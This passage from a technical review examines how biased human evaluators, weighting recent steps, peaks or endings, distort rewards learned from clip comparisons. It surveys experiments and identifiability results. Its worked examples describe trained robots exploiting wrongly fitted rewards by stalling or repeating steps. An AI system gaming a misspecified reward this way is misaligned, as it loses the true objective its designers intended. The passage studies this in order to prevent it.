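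These rewards go up and down, so no β fits them, however small δ is. The step just before the delivery gains credit, the step before that must lose some so that their clip still has the right total, and the pattern continues backwards. Recency leakage is therefore not, in general, a form of conflation, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

The leakage can still be unsafe even if it doesn't meet the definition. If δ is above 0.2 and the robot can repeat the second or fourth step, doing so earns a fitted reward of more than 1 per step, which is higher than the fitted average for the whole round, even though the true reward is 0.

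Both failures depend on data that contain no clips of the robot stalling. Once the robot stalls, new clips would contain the same poor step twice in a row. In the three-state example, any evaluator whose weights are positive and average 1 would score such a clip at −2, while the fitted reward predicts 25. Adding enough of these clips to the data would correct the reward, but a robot trained once on a fixed set of comparisons would keep stalling.

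## Experiments with biased evaluators

Few experiments test these predictions directly. Researchers have simulated evaluators who weight later steps more heavily, then fitted an unweighted sum of rewards to the evaluators' choices. The other relevant studies examine real people's choices or biased demonstrators.

### Simulated recency

Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots on four tasks with an evaluator who applies recency weights with γ = 0.9 to clips of 25 or 50 steps. They ran each test ten times and plotted the results for this evaluator, but identified random errors as the main problem. *RIME* gives numbers for the same kind of evaluator, averaged over five runs with 50-step clips. The table shows how PEBBLE, a common method that fits a summed reward, did with three evaluators.

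| Task | Evaluator sums exactly | Recency weights | Sums, but 30% of answers flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 877 | 763 | 431 |
| Quadruped (return) | 620 | 623 | 125 |
| Button press (success rate) | 100% | 99.8% | 22% |
| Hammer (success rate) | 37% | 48% | 9% |

Recency weights lowered the score noticeably only for the walker, and that drop is about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. *RIME* also tests two other learning methods on these tasks, making twelve comparisons in total between summing and recency. Only one difference exceeds two standard errors, a drop from 959 to 952.

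This is surprising because the weights are steep. If the rewards of the 50 steps were independent, the recency score would have a correlation of only 0.61 with the sum. For normally distributed scores, the two would rank arccos(0.61)/π = 29% of pairs differently, almost the share of random flips that ruined training.

The disagreements probably do less harm than random flips, which can affect any pair, because they occur mostly when the two sums are close. Steps within a clip of steady walking also tend to have similar rewards, so the real share of reversed answers should be well below 29%. One step gets credit for another's reward only if the behaviour has a direction in time, so this problem matters less for a repetitive gait than for a task with stages. The hammer task has stages, but its success rate varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 40 points or more) that five runs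 could easily fail to show a moderate effect.

*RIME*'s method filters out suspicious answers, and reverses an answer if the fitted model assigned it a probability below 0.1%. This makes sense for random mistakes, but with a biased evaluator the filter could remove the answers that reveal the bias, such as a strong preference between two clips with the same steps in a different order.

In the same paper, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot, knowing only that it should learn backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted the sum of a reward that experts had written for the task. With 100 of these answers, the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips using the filtered method. The students may have summed a different reward, made mistakes or not summed at all, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

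### People who prefer later clips

In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) studied simulated robot arms doing tasks such as opening a window. They cut 20-step clips, each about a second long, from the behaviour of a trained arm, and asked evaluators which of two clips better achieved the objective. The evaluators clearly preferred clips from later in the task, but they were the researchers themselves and gave only 20 answers per task.

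Luan and colleagues interpret this as a *stage reward bias*. They split the reward into two parts,

r(s,a) = r_stage(s) + r_sa(s,a),

where the first part is the average reward of the current stage (reaching for the handle, say, or pulling it) and the second is how good the action is within that stage. On this reading, people simply value later stages more, and they may be adding up their rewards perfectly well.

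Another possible explanation is that later clips end closer to the goal, and people give credit for what they expect to happen next. The instruction to judge by the objective would encourage this. Recency weighting concerns a step's position within the clip, but the study varied the clip's position within the task. If every step of one clip is better than every step of the other, sum, peak, end and recency evaluators all prefer the same clip.

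The result counts somewhat against the regret model of Knox and colleagues, at least for this question. All the clips came from a well-trained arm, so their regret should have been close to zero, and the model predicts that evaluators would be nearly indifferent between them.

Two more clips could help tell the explanations apart. In one, the arm rests on the window handle throughout, and in the other it moves towards the handle and reaches it at the last moment. If later stages are worth more in themselves, people should prefer the resting arm. If people add the value of the final state, their preference should be weak, because both clips end with the arm at the handle. If they judge by regret, they should prefer the arm that made progress. This matters for training because a robot that learns a high reward for late stages has an incentive to stay in them.

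Luan and colleagues also tested a controlled bias in an artificial task with 100 stages and five actions in each. Each action had a random reward from 0 to 10, and each stage had a random reward from 0 to an adjustable maximum. One learner compared random pairs of actions from anywhere in the task, while the other compared actions only within the same stage. The learner that compared within stages needed fewer comparisons to learn a good policy.

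In a batch of 200 random pairs, only about two have both actions in the same stage. When the stage rewards are large, they determine almost all the other answers, which then provide little information about which action to take. Luan and colleagues also claim that random pairs need more comparisons even without a large bias, but their proof seems to contain a counting error. With two stages of two actions each, 6 of the 24 possible rankings order the actions correctly within both stages, while their formula gives 2. With the correct count, their argument gives no difference between the two learners.

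They tracked the error in the learned reward as well as the reward earned per episode. In this task, comparisons within a stage give no information about the stage rewards, so the learned reward can be far from the true one. But the robot passes through every stage whatever it does, so this error doesn't reduce the reward it earns. The experiment also doesn't test how people combine steps, because it compares single actions.

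Comparing clips from similar stages of a task also helps when the evaluator has no bias. On a door-opening task with an evaluator who summed rewards exactly, it raised the average success rate over five runs from 29% to 78% after 2,000 comparisons. It might also protect against evaluators who look ahead, because clips from the same stage start with similar prospects.

### What people's choices teach a robot

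Knox and colleagues' delivery game allows a stricter test, because the researchers set the rewards and could measure the true return of any learned policy. The geometric mean probability assigned to people's actual choices was 57% under the regret model and 54% under the summed-reward model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither model predicts single choices well, but policies learned with the regret model tended to perform better than those learned with the summed-reward model, whether the choices came from people or simulations.

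This comparison covers one kind of grid world and two models. Nobody appears to have fitted a peak, end or recency rule to the 1,812 choices. Knox and colleagues have published the data, so a first test would need no new participants.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the evaluators instead of the model. They trained one group of people to judge clips by summed reward and another by regret, then had each person compare 50 pairs. Both groups followed their assigned rule more closely than an untrained control group. Learning from the regret group produced near-optimal policies more often than learning from the control group. Learning from the group trained to sum worked comparatively poorly, even though the learner assumed that these people summed rewards.

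So a closer match between evaluators and the standard model doesn't guarantee a better policy. One likely reason is that comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine a constant in the reward. Training people out of a peak or end bias wouldn't fix that.

### Biased demonstrators

The most systematic experiments on irrational people study demonstrations rather than comparisons. Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds of irrational demonstrator in 20 random tasks, each with ten states and two actions. After watching up to 30 steps, the learner computed the exact probability of each of 64 candidate rewards. They scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that ignores the data and gives every candidate equal probability scores log 64 = 4.16.

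When the learner wrongly assumed that the demonstrator was rational apart from some noise, its loss could be higher than if it had learned nothing. A wrong model can make a learner confident in the wrong reward. The wrong model also raised the loss by much more than the loss varied between kinds of irrationality when the learner had the right model.

In one example, a 5 × 5 grid has a large reward at the top and a small one at the bottom, and the demonstrator plans at most four steps ahead. Only the bottom reward is within four steps of the start, so the demonstrator walks towards it. A learner that assumes long-range planning infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

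When the learner modelled the person correctly, irrational behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, ignoring the data gave a loss of 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, which left the loss at 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the loss fell to 0.690. In many of the random tasks, a learner that knew the type of irrationality but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

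One of the simulated demonstrators pursued the highest single reward along a path instead of the sum. This is the closest these experiments come to a peak rule. With enough data and a suitable strength of bias, a learner given the rule inferred the reward better from this demonstrator than from a rational one.

Irrationality probably doesn't make comparisons more informative, as it can with demonstrations. A rational demonstrator reveals little about places that aren't worth visiting because they never go there, but a bias can send them there. An evaluator who compares clips judges whatever the software shows them, so they can reveal the value of a bad step without choosing to take it. The danger of confidently assuming the wrong model applies more readily to comparisons, since fitting a summed-reward model to many biased choices can also produce a precise but wrong reward.

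Hong and colleagues measured how quickly such errors grow. In three grid worlds, a robot could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal of unknown value. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. As the bias grew, their behaviour moved further from the learner's model, and the error in the inferred value rose less than in proportion to that gap. The same was true in a spacecraft-landing game, where the demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play.

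To test real human behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation policy. The reward error shrank as the models got closer to the imitation policy, and no small error in a model led to a disastrous inference.

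That is good news for people who want to improve models of human behaviour, but these tests had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. They therefore can't show whether credit for one step is wrongly given to another, or whether a small error in a reward with many parts creates a loop that the robot can exploit.

### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to simulate evaluators who judge by peaks, endings or early steps and then fit a summed reward to their comparisons. *To Go Far, Go Together* reports that its noisy evaluator produced reward models quite different from those of an exact evaluator, but the noisy evaluator combines recency with four other flaws, so the effect of recency alone can't be determined.

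A very small simulation would fill much of the gap. Suppose the robot that loads, carries and delivers cups in rounds, earning 0, 0 and 3 for the three steps, can instead wipe the table for 1.2 a step. It can also stall by repeating the loading or carrying step any number of times. Episodes are long and fixed in length. Wiping is best, since rounds average only 1 per step. The clips show the robot either completing rounds in order or wiping, and never stalling.

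For this task, we can work out by hand what happens with unlimited comparisons. The recency evaluator gives each step three times the weight of the one before, and the primacy evaluator does the reverse. The table shows what the robot learns to do and the true reward it loses per step.

| Evaluation rule | Two-step clips | Ten-step clips |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | wipes (0) | wipes (0) |
| Recency | keeps carrying (1.2) | wipes (0) |
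| Primacy | keeps loading (1.2) | wipes (0) |
| Peak | completes rounds (0.2) | rounds, loading and carrying tie (0.2 to 1.2) |
| End | keeps carrying (1.2) | wipes (0) |

For example, with weights of 1/3 and 1, the recency evaluator scores "load, carry" at 0, "carry, deliver" at 3, "deliver, load" at 1 and "wipe, wipe" at 1.6. The summed-reward model fits all four scores exactly with rewards of −1 for loading, 1 for carrying, 2 for delivering and 0.8 for wiping. Under these rewards, carrying forever looks better than wiping. All the other fits in the table are also exact.

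Longer clips hurt learning when the evaluator judges by peaks. Every ten-step clip of rounds contains a delivery and scores 3, so the model gives loading, carrying and delivering 0.3 each, and wiping only 0.12. These rewards no longer show which part of the round matters. The rewards fitted to a peak-end evaluator are the average of those fitted to a peak evaluator and an end evaluator. With ten-step clips, a robot using them completes rounds and loses 0.2.

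The safe results for recency, primacy and end in the last column depend on the clip length. A ten-step clip of rounds begins and ends with the same kind of step. With 11-step clips, the recency and end robots would go back to carrying forever, and the primacy robot to loading forever. A real experiment should therefore let the robot sometimes take a step out of order, so that the results don't depend on how the clip length lines up with the round.

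The simulation should run all five rules at both lengths, with a few hundred and then many thousands of noisy comparisons, and repeat each run with different random seeds. The main outcome should be policy regret, because accuracy on held-out comparisons can be perfect while the robot stalls. A second round of comparisons, including clips of the newly trained robot, would show whether fresh data corrects the failures. It should correct the recency failure, since a clip of carrying twice truly scores 0 while the first fit predicts 2. For a peak evaluator, fresh clips of stalling should break the tie between rounds, loading and carrying, but two-step clips of rounds and wiping would still make rounds look better than wiping.

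## Learning the evaluation rule together with the reward

If an evaluator's rule were known, a learner could fit that rule instead of a plain sum. The learner still could not infer some rewards, but the fit would no longer distort the others. In practice, the learner has to infer both the rule and the reward from the same choices, and many combinations of the two explain those choices.

Position weights are the simplest example of this. If rewards can depend on time, step t adds w_t · r_t to a clip's score. The choices identify only this product, since doubling w_t and halving r_t leaves them unchanged.

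For example, suppose an evaluator takes off 1 point for a spill in the first half of a clip and 3 points for a spill in the second half. The true reward for every spill may be −1, with the evaluator giving the second half three times the weight. Or the evaluator may sum correctly, and the true reward for a late spill may be −3 because the robot has no time left to wipe it up. In both cases, the evaluator prefers two early spills to one late spill 73% of the time. But a robot that must choose between them should accept the late spill in the first case and the two early spills in the second.

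Rewards that can depend on the whole history make the problem worse. A record of the best moment so far can turn a peak into a sum, and the same approach works for any rule if each step earns the amount by which it changes the clip's score:

r̂_t = U(first t steps) − U(first t − 1 steps).

If an empty clip scores 0, these amounts add up to U(σ), so every evaluator makes the same choices as someone who sums history-dependent rewards.

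### Any reward fits some evaluator

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result for a machine that observes a person's behavior. It describes the person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) equals that policy.

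Their first theorem is that every reward belongs to some compatible pair. This is true because any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. The same argument works for comparisons, with a rule that ignores the step rewards and gives each clip a score that fits the observed choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that for any policy the machine picks, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

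The simplest explanation may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair. One such pair combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of 0 everywhere. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, so all their behaviour is perfectly rational.

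Choosing the simpler explanation can't determine the sign of the reward either. An evaluator who likes steady carrying and picks the clip with the higher total reward makes the same choices as one who hates it and picks the clip with the lower total. The second description is longer by only a few minus signs, but a robot that accepted it would deliberately spill coffee.

These results require a programming language that can express basic operations such as negation briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any sensible account of a person's biases is more complicated than the absurd ones.

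The theorem assumes the machine knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly, so more observations wouldn't help. It also allows any planner, and this is the assumption to give up. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning needs some *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational. Observation alone can't supply these.

When learning from comparisons of clips, it helps a great deal to assume that an evaluator scores a one-step clip by that step's reward. The learner can then estimate the rewards from one-step clips and use longer clips to find the evaluation rule. The assumption holds for sums, means, peaks and endings, but it excludes rules that ignore rewards or reverse their sign, and no comparison can test it.

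### Comparisons that separate the rule from the reward

The most direct test of position weights is to show the same steps in a different order. Swapping step a at position i with step b at position j changes the score by

(w_i − w_j)(r_a − r_b).

Swapping the order of two steps in a clip doesn't change the plain sum of their rewards, provided that a step's reward doesn't depend on when it happens. If the evaluator still prefers one order, and both clips finish in the same state, the weights must be unequal. One-step comparisons show which of the two steps is better, and therefore whether the evaluator favours early or late positions.

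Repeating steps can distinguish a sum from a mean or a peak, whereas reordering them can't, because none of the three depends on order. Four identical steps have four times the sum of one such step, but the same mean, peak and ending. The test needs two kinds of step, because an evaluator who sums would also be indifferent to repeating a step worth 0.

A small design shows how these tests work together. Suppose a steady step is worth 3 and a shaky one 1, and the evaluator uses the mixture

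U = λ × sum + a × mean + b × peak + c × end, with λ + a + b + c = 1,

where the peak is the best moment. The learner knows neither the rewards nor the weights, which are λ = 0.2, a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.2. The table gives the share of evaluators' choices that favour the clip named first.

| Comparison | Sum | Mean | Peak | End | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady vs shaky | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
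| Shaky, steady vs steady, shaky | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 60% |
| Steady, steady vs steady, shaky | 88% | 73% | 50% | 88% | 77% |
| Shaky, steady vs shaky, shaky | 88% | 73% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Steady, steady vs steady | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |

The log-odds in the last column are 2, 0.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6, and they determine everything:

- The single steps differ by 2 points.
- Reversing the order changes the score by 0.4, which is 2c, so c = 0.2.
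- Replacing a final shaky step with a steady one adds 1.6 after a shaky step but only 1.2 after a steady one, because the clip then already has a steady peak. The difference is 2b, so b = 0.2.
- "Steady, steady" beats "shaky, shaky" by 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.4. For this mixture the gap is 2(1 + λ), so λ = 0.2, which leaves a = 0.4.
- A second steady step adds λ times its reward. That is 0.6, so a steady step is worth 3 and a shaky one 1.

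If evaluators answer each question 400 times, the standard error is about 0.05 for c and 0.09 for b, but 0.14 for λ, which is too large to distinguish a λ of 0.2 from 0. Longer repetitions give a more precise estimate of λ. Comparing four steady steps with one, and four shaky steps with one, gives log-odds of 1.8 and 0.6. Their difference is 6λ, and 400 answers to each question reduce the standard error of λ to about 0.03.

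The design also assumes that evaluators are equally noisy for short and long clips. Someone who sums rewards but is half as sensitive to differences between two-step clips chooses between them exactly as someone who uses the mean. Repetition is less vulnerable to this problem, because an evaluator who ignores duration is indifferent to it however noisy they are. It would be a larger problem if people judged single steps by one rule and longer clips by another, because the one-step rewards would then be a poor basis for interpreting the longer clips.

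One could also estimate the mixture from ordinary comparisons, but this would take many more answers because peak-end and average scores are strongly correlated in ordinary experiences.

### When the necessary clips can't exist

In many tasks, the steps can't be reordered. A robot can't deliver a cup before loading it, for example. In the regular cycle of loading, carrying and delivering, a recency evaluator with true rewards of 0, 0 and 3 made the same choices between two-step clips as someone who sums rewards of −1.5, 1.5 and 3. A clip with its steps reversed would distinguish the two, but the robot never produces one.

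One-step clips would still distinguish the two evaluators. The recency evaluator is indifferent between loading and carrying, whereas the summing evaluator prefers carrying 95% of the time. If single steps are too hard to judge, an experimenter could edit the video to show steps in an impossible order, but people might then react to how strange the clip looks.

If the state includes a clock or a draining battery, no step can happen at two different times, so a swap always changes the steps themselves. The experimenter can instead change which part of the trajectory the clips show. Suppose the robot either spills or doesn't spill at step 20, then carries on identically. One pair of clips begins at step 20 and another ends there. The spill lowers the reward by the same amount in both pairs, but it comes first in one and last in the other, so the ratio of the log-odds of preferring the clip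 without the spill is the ratio of the first weight to the last. If the evaluator sums the rewards, the log-odds are equal even if late spills really are worse.

This distinguishes weights from time-dependent rewards only if the two versions of the episode become the same again after the spill. A puddle that stays in view would affect every later frame. Evaluators who think about what happens next may also react more strongly when the clip stops at the spill.

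Placing windows at random is a simpler precaution for a learner that still fits a plain sum. It spreads the position weights over the steps, though unevenly near the ends of an episode. In a ten-step episode with three-step windows and position weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the first step always comes first in its clip, so its weight is 0.5. The second step's weight averages 0.75, the next six average 1.17, the ninth averages 1.5 and the last is always 2. If steps are independent, both clips in a pair come from the same window and the model takes the time step as input, the fitted rewards are scaled by these average weights. The last step then gets four times as much credit per point of reward as the first. Letting windows extend past the ends of the episode, with still frames as padding, would even out the weights if people valued the still frames at 0.

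Random placement doesn't stop credit from spreading between neighbouring steps. In the example with the regular round, the clips were already cut at random, and carrying still gained 1.5 points. Random placement doesn't correct for peaks either, because the best moment counts equally wherever it falls.

### Learning the weights with a neural network

*Preference Transformer* learns weights and rewards together from ordinary comparisons. Kim and colleagues give each clip the score

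w_1 r̂_1 + … + w_H r̂_H,

where r̂_t can depend on every step up to t, and w_t on the whole clip. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, computes both.

For each step t, the network produces the reward r̂_t and two lists of numbers, a query q_t and a key k_t. The product q_i · k_t measures how relevant step t is to step i. The network turns these products into positive shares that add up to 1 for each i, and averages the shares over all i:

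w_t = (1/H) Σ_i [exp(q_i · k_t) / Σ_u exp(q_i · k_u)].

The weights in a clip always add up to 1, so the score is a weighted mean. With constant rewards, a clip of 20 steps scores the same as one of 10. For clips of equal length, normalizing the weights this way only changes the scale, but the model can't represent someone who cares about duration unless the rewards grow with the history.

To train the robot, Kim and colleagues discard the weights and use only the reward of the latest step, which the network computes from the last H steps. This is right if the weights describe the evaluator's bias and the rewards describe the evaluator's values, but the training doesn't guarantee that they do.

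With a peak evaluator, the network may learn the wrong step rewards. It could learn the true ones and put almost all the weight on the best step in the clip, but it could also put almost all the weight on the last step and set the reward there to the highest true reward so far. Both versions give every clip its peak score, so they predict every choice equally well.

The two versions train robots to behave differently. With ten-step clips, the second version rewards a good step when it happens and again at each of the next nine steps. One step worth 1 then earns 10 in total. Ten consecutive steps worth 0.5 each earn 9.5, because 19 ten-step windows include at least one of them and each window adds 0.5. A robot trained on this version therefore chooses the single good step, although the true totals are 1 and 5. More comparisons of ten-step clips wouldn't reveal the mistake, but one-step clips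 with known rewards would.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 100 to 1,000 human comparisons per task, which they made themselves. They then trained robots by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour instead of new trials. The table shows average scores, where 100 means expert performance or success on every attempt.

| Tasks | True task reward | Equal weights, no history | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
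|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The learned weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or fell on its back, which fits the idea that people judge by such moments. The method also taught a simulated hopping robot to do double backflips, which a reward without history failed to do. But that task requires counting rotations, so the result is evidence for using history in the reward rather than for the learned weights.

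The gains probably do not come from correcting a bias in how people combine moments, because *Preference Transformer* also did well with simulated evaluators who summed the true rewards exactly. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history gives the robot a more helpful reward to train on.

Better tuning can also close much of the gap. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) retrained the equal-weight model on eight of the same tasks, using the same human comparisons. The model's average score rose from 67.6 to 83.7, and it beat *Preference Transformer* on average (79.2) and on five of the eight tasks. The eight did not include the maze tasks, where learned weights had their largest lead.

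Part of the retraining used random sub-sections of the clips. This resembles random window placement, but the label still comes from a person who saw the whole clip. If that person judged by the ending, a sub-section without the ending gets a label unrelated to its contents.

### Why a successful robot doesn't prove the reward right

High scores are weaker evidence about the reward than they seem, especially in offline training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained robots on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true ones. On many standard datasets, the robots still performed well, sometimes better than robots trained on the true reward. The algorithms included the one Kim and colleagues used.

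Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of cautious algorithms and helpful data. Offline algorithms avoid actions that might lead to situations missing from the recordings. If the recordings stop when a robot falls, keeping to recorded situations keeps the robot upright, whatever the reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) similarly found that many tasks in a popular collection hardly need a reward, although performance fell considerably in a maze with randomly chosen goals.

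The large differences between methods in Kim and colleagues' maze tasks suggest that the reward matters there too. But a reward can be good enough for one maze and still set the wrong trade-offs for another task. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a baseline. For evaluation rules, a stricter test would have the robot choose between plans that the competing explanations rank differently, such as a plan with two early spills and a plan with one late spill.

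### Guessing which moments mattered

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the plain sum but add a guess about which steps deserve credit. They train a *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next, and record how much attention it gives to each earlier step. If step t gets a share α_t of the attention and the clip's predicted return is Ĝ, an extra term in the loss pulls the predicted reward r̂_t towards α_t · Ĝ.

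This raised the average score from 0.56 to 0.66 on robot-arm tasks and from 0.48 to 0.59 on movement tasks, compared with the standard method PEBBLE. Spreading the return evenly over the steps gave results similar to PEBBLE's, so the attention shares seemed to help. But all the evaluators in these comparisons were simulated and summed the true rewards, apart from deliberate random errors in one test. The results therefore show that the guess can save data, but they don't show whether it corrects for people judging by peaks or endings.

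The guess can also push rewards in the wrong direction. The brisk cup robot's clip had a return of 6, so if the world model gives 30% of its attention to the spill, the target for that step is +1.8, although its true reward is −2. Other comparisons can counteract this, but a peak evaluator's judgement is already hard to interpret when a good clip contains a dramatic mistake. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the moments that matter for prediction may not be the ones that matter to people.

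### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also try to get evaluators to judge the way the model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to judge clips from the delivery game by either summed reward or regret (how far a clip's actions fall short of the best ones).

One intervention displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside the clip, without instructions to use it. In another, people learned to calculate the target score and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. The simplest only replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one about which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage summing, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage attention to regret. The table shows how often choices agreed with the target rule, first in the control group and then after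 the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with the sum | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then judging a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Training had a large effect on whether people summed rewards, and the effect carried over to a game with different rewards. Rewording one sentence, so that the question asked directly for the path with the highest score, had about half as large an effect. The trained groups also got the reworded question, so their results combine both interventions.

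The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each person's 50 or so answers as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. In the study of question wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the data of 33 of the 60 participants because they misunderstood the task or didn't pay attention. A less heavily screened group of evaluators might respond differently.

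Participants could follow the sum rule without agreeing with it. People trained to sum rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, and their average was 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. People trained on regret averaged 6.3 for the regret rule. This matters outside the laboratory because evaluators may return to their own way of judging, and nobody can check their answers against known rewards.

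A follow-up test supports the idea that an undetermined constant caused the poor policies learned from people trained to sum rewards. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early, the summed-reward model produced near-optimal policies more often.

None of these interventions targeted peaks or endings. Pairs of clips with the same steps in a different order would be convenient for training people and measuring the result, because someone who sums rewards should be indifferent between the two clips whatever they value. The interface would have to let people report indifference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded every "can't tell" response, which is the correct response to two clips with equal sums.

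## When the evaluator's rule is itself the true objective

Training people to sum rewards makes sense only if the sum is the true objective. So far, a robot that gave up part of the total for a better ending has counted as failing, but it acted correctly if the evaluator is right to care about the ending.

### The case for the sum

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that people's overall judgements of their own experiences can be wrong. They distinguish *instant utility*, how good or bad a moment feels, from *remembered utility*, the later judgement of the whole episode. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them.

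People with normal memory also misjudge past experiences. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of the cases. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. On average, patients who had the extra minute rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

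Kahneman and his co-authors propose three axioms for how good an episode really was, which they call its total utility:

1. Adding neutral moments, neither good nor bad, doesn't change an episode's total utility.
2. Making a moment better never makes the episode worse.
3. Replacing part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility makes the whole episode better.

They prove that these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by a sum (strictly, an integral) over time of a non-decreasing function of instant utility. This function is 0 at neutral moments. Its value at each moment corresponds to the step reward here, and the order of the moments does not matter.

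The mean and the end rule break the first axiom, because adding a neutral moment to the end of a pleasant episode lowers its score under both. The peak-end rule also breaks the third axiom. Under this rule, an episode with steps worth 2 and 2 scores 2, while one with steps worth 3 and 0 scores 1.5. Adding a final step worth 2 to each changes the scores to 2 and 2.5, which reverses their order.

Someone who cares about endings can reject the axioms. A stronger argument is that people seem to abandon the biased judgement when they see exactly what they are choosing between. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people chose between descriptions of a short and a longer painful trial like those in the cold-water experiment. They almost always chose the short one, although most people who judge such descriptions one at a time rate the longer trial as better.

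The theory applies only where someone has already decided that what counts is how the moments feel. The experiments behind it also used short episodes that people went through passively.

### The case for the whole episode

The philosopher Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that the value of a life is the sum of how well each moment goes. He imagines two lives with the same moments of well-being in opposite order. One starts in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and the other starts with a blissful childhood and ends in misery. He thinks most people would call the first life better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls the view that this order matters the "shape of a life hypothesis", finds it plausible and asks what could explain it.

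Kahneman and his co-authors can explain many effects of order without giving up the sum. For example, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. That difference already appears in how the afternoon feels, so instant utility includes it. This doesn't answer Velleman, because he stipulates that the moments in the two lives are equally good. The disagreement is about whether anything about the whole can still matter once every moment has been counted. *A new well-being atomism* defends the view that nothing else matters, and aims to show that it can still account for the relationships between moments.

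The preference for a life that improves also seems to persist when people compare the options directly, unlike the preference for the longer painful trial. But Velleman relies on intuition here, not a survey.

Velleman's argument gives little support to recency weights or the peak-end rule. He doubts that later goods count for more just because they are later. If a politician could have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, Velleman suspects he would be indifferent. In Velleman's view, the value of a life depends on how its events fit together. An election victory after years of struggle and a lottery win that lets the politician retire could make him equally well off from moment to moment, but only the victory makes the struggle worthwhile. If this is right, two episodes with identical step rewards can differ in value, so no evaluation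 rule that uses only step rewards can be the true objective.

The case against summing rewards is simpler for machines, because some tasks have goals that are not sums. Tang and colleagues mention drug discovery, where the aim may be to find the single best compound, and network routing, where the weakest link limits the whole path. Someone who judges such a drug search by its best compound is applying the task's actual goal, not misremembering the search.

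Another difficulty is that evaluators often see short clips, while the robot has to act over whole episodes. Suppose a peak-end evaluator compares an episode whose steps are worth 3, 0, 0 and 3 with one whose four steps are each worth 2.5. If the evaluator judges whole episodes, the first scores higher, 3 to 2.5. If the software cuts each episode into two equal clips and adds up the scores, the second scores higher, 5 to 4.5. An objective shouldn't depend on where the software cuts, so the case for adopting the evaluator's rule is strongest when people judge complete episodes.

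### One fitted reward, two verdicts

If the evaluator's rule is the true objective, the relevant loss is the drop in expected score under that rule rather than the policy regret measured against the sum. The table applies both measures to the fitted rewards from earlier examples.

| Evaluation rule | Trained robot's choice | Alternative | Loss in summed reward | Loss in evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
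| Recency, with weights 0.5, 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Peak-end | Two steps worth −8, then ten worth −4 | Two steps worth −8 | 40 | 0 |
| Peak | A 1% chance of one step worth 1, otherwise nothing | Ten certain steps worth 0.5 | 4.99 | 0.49 |

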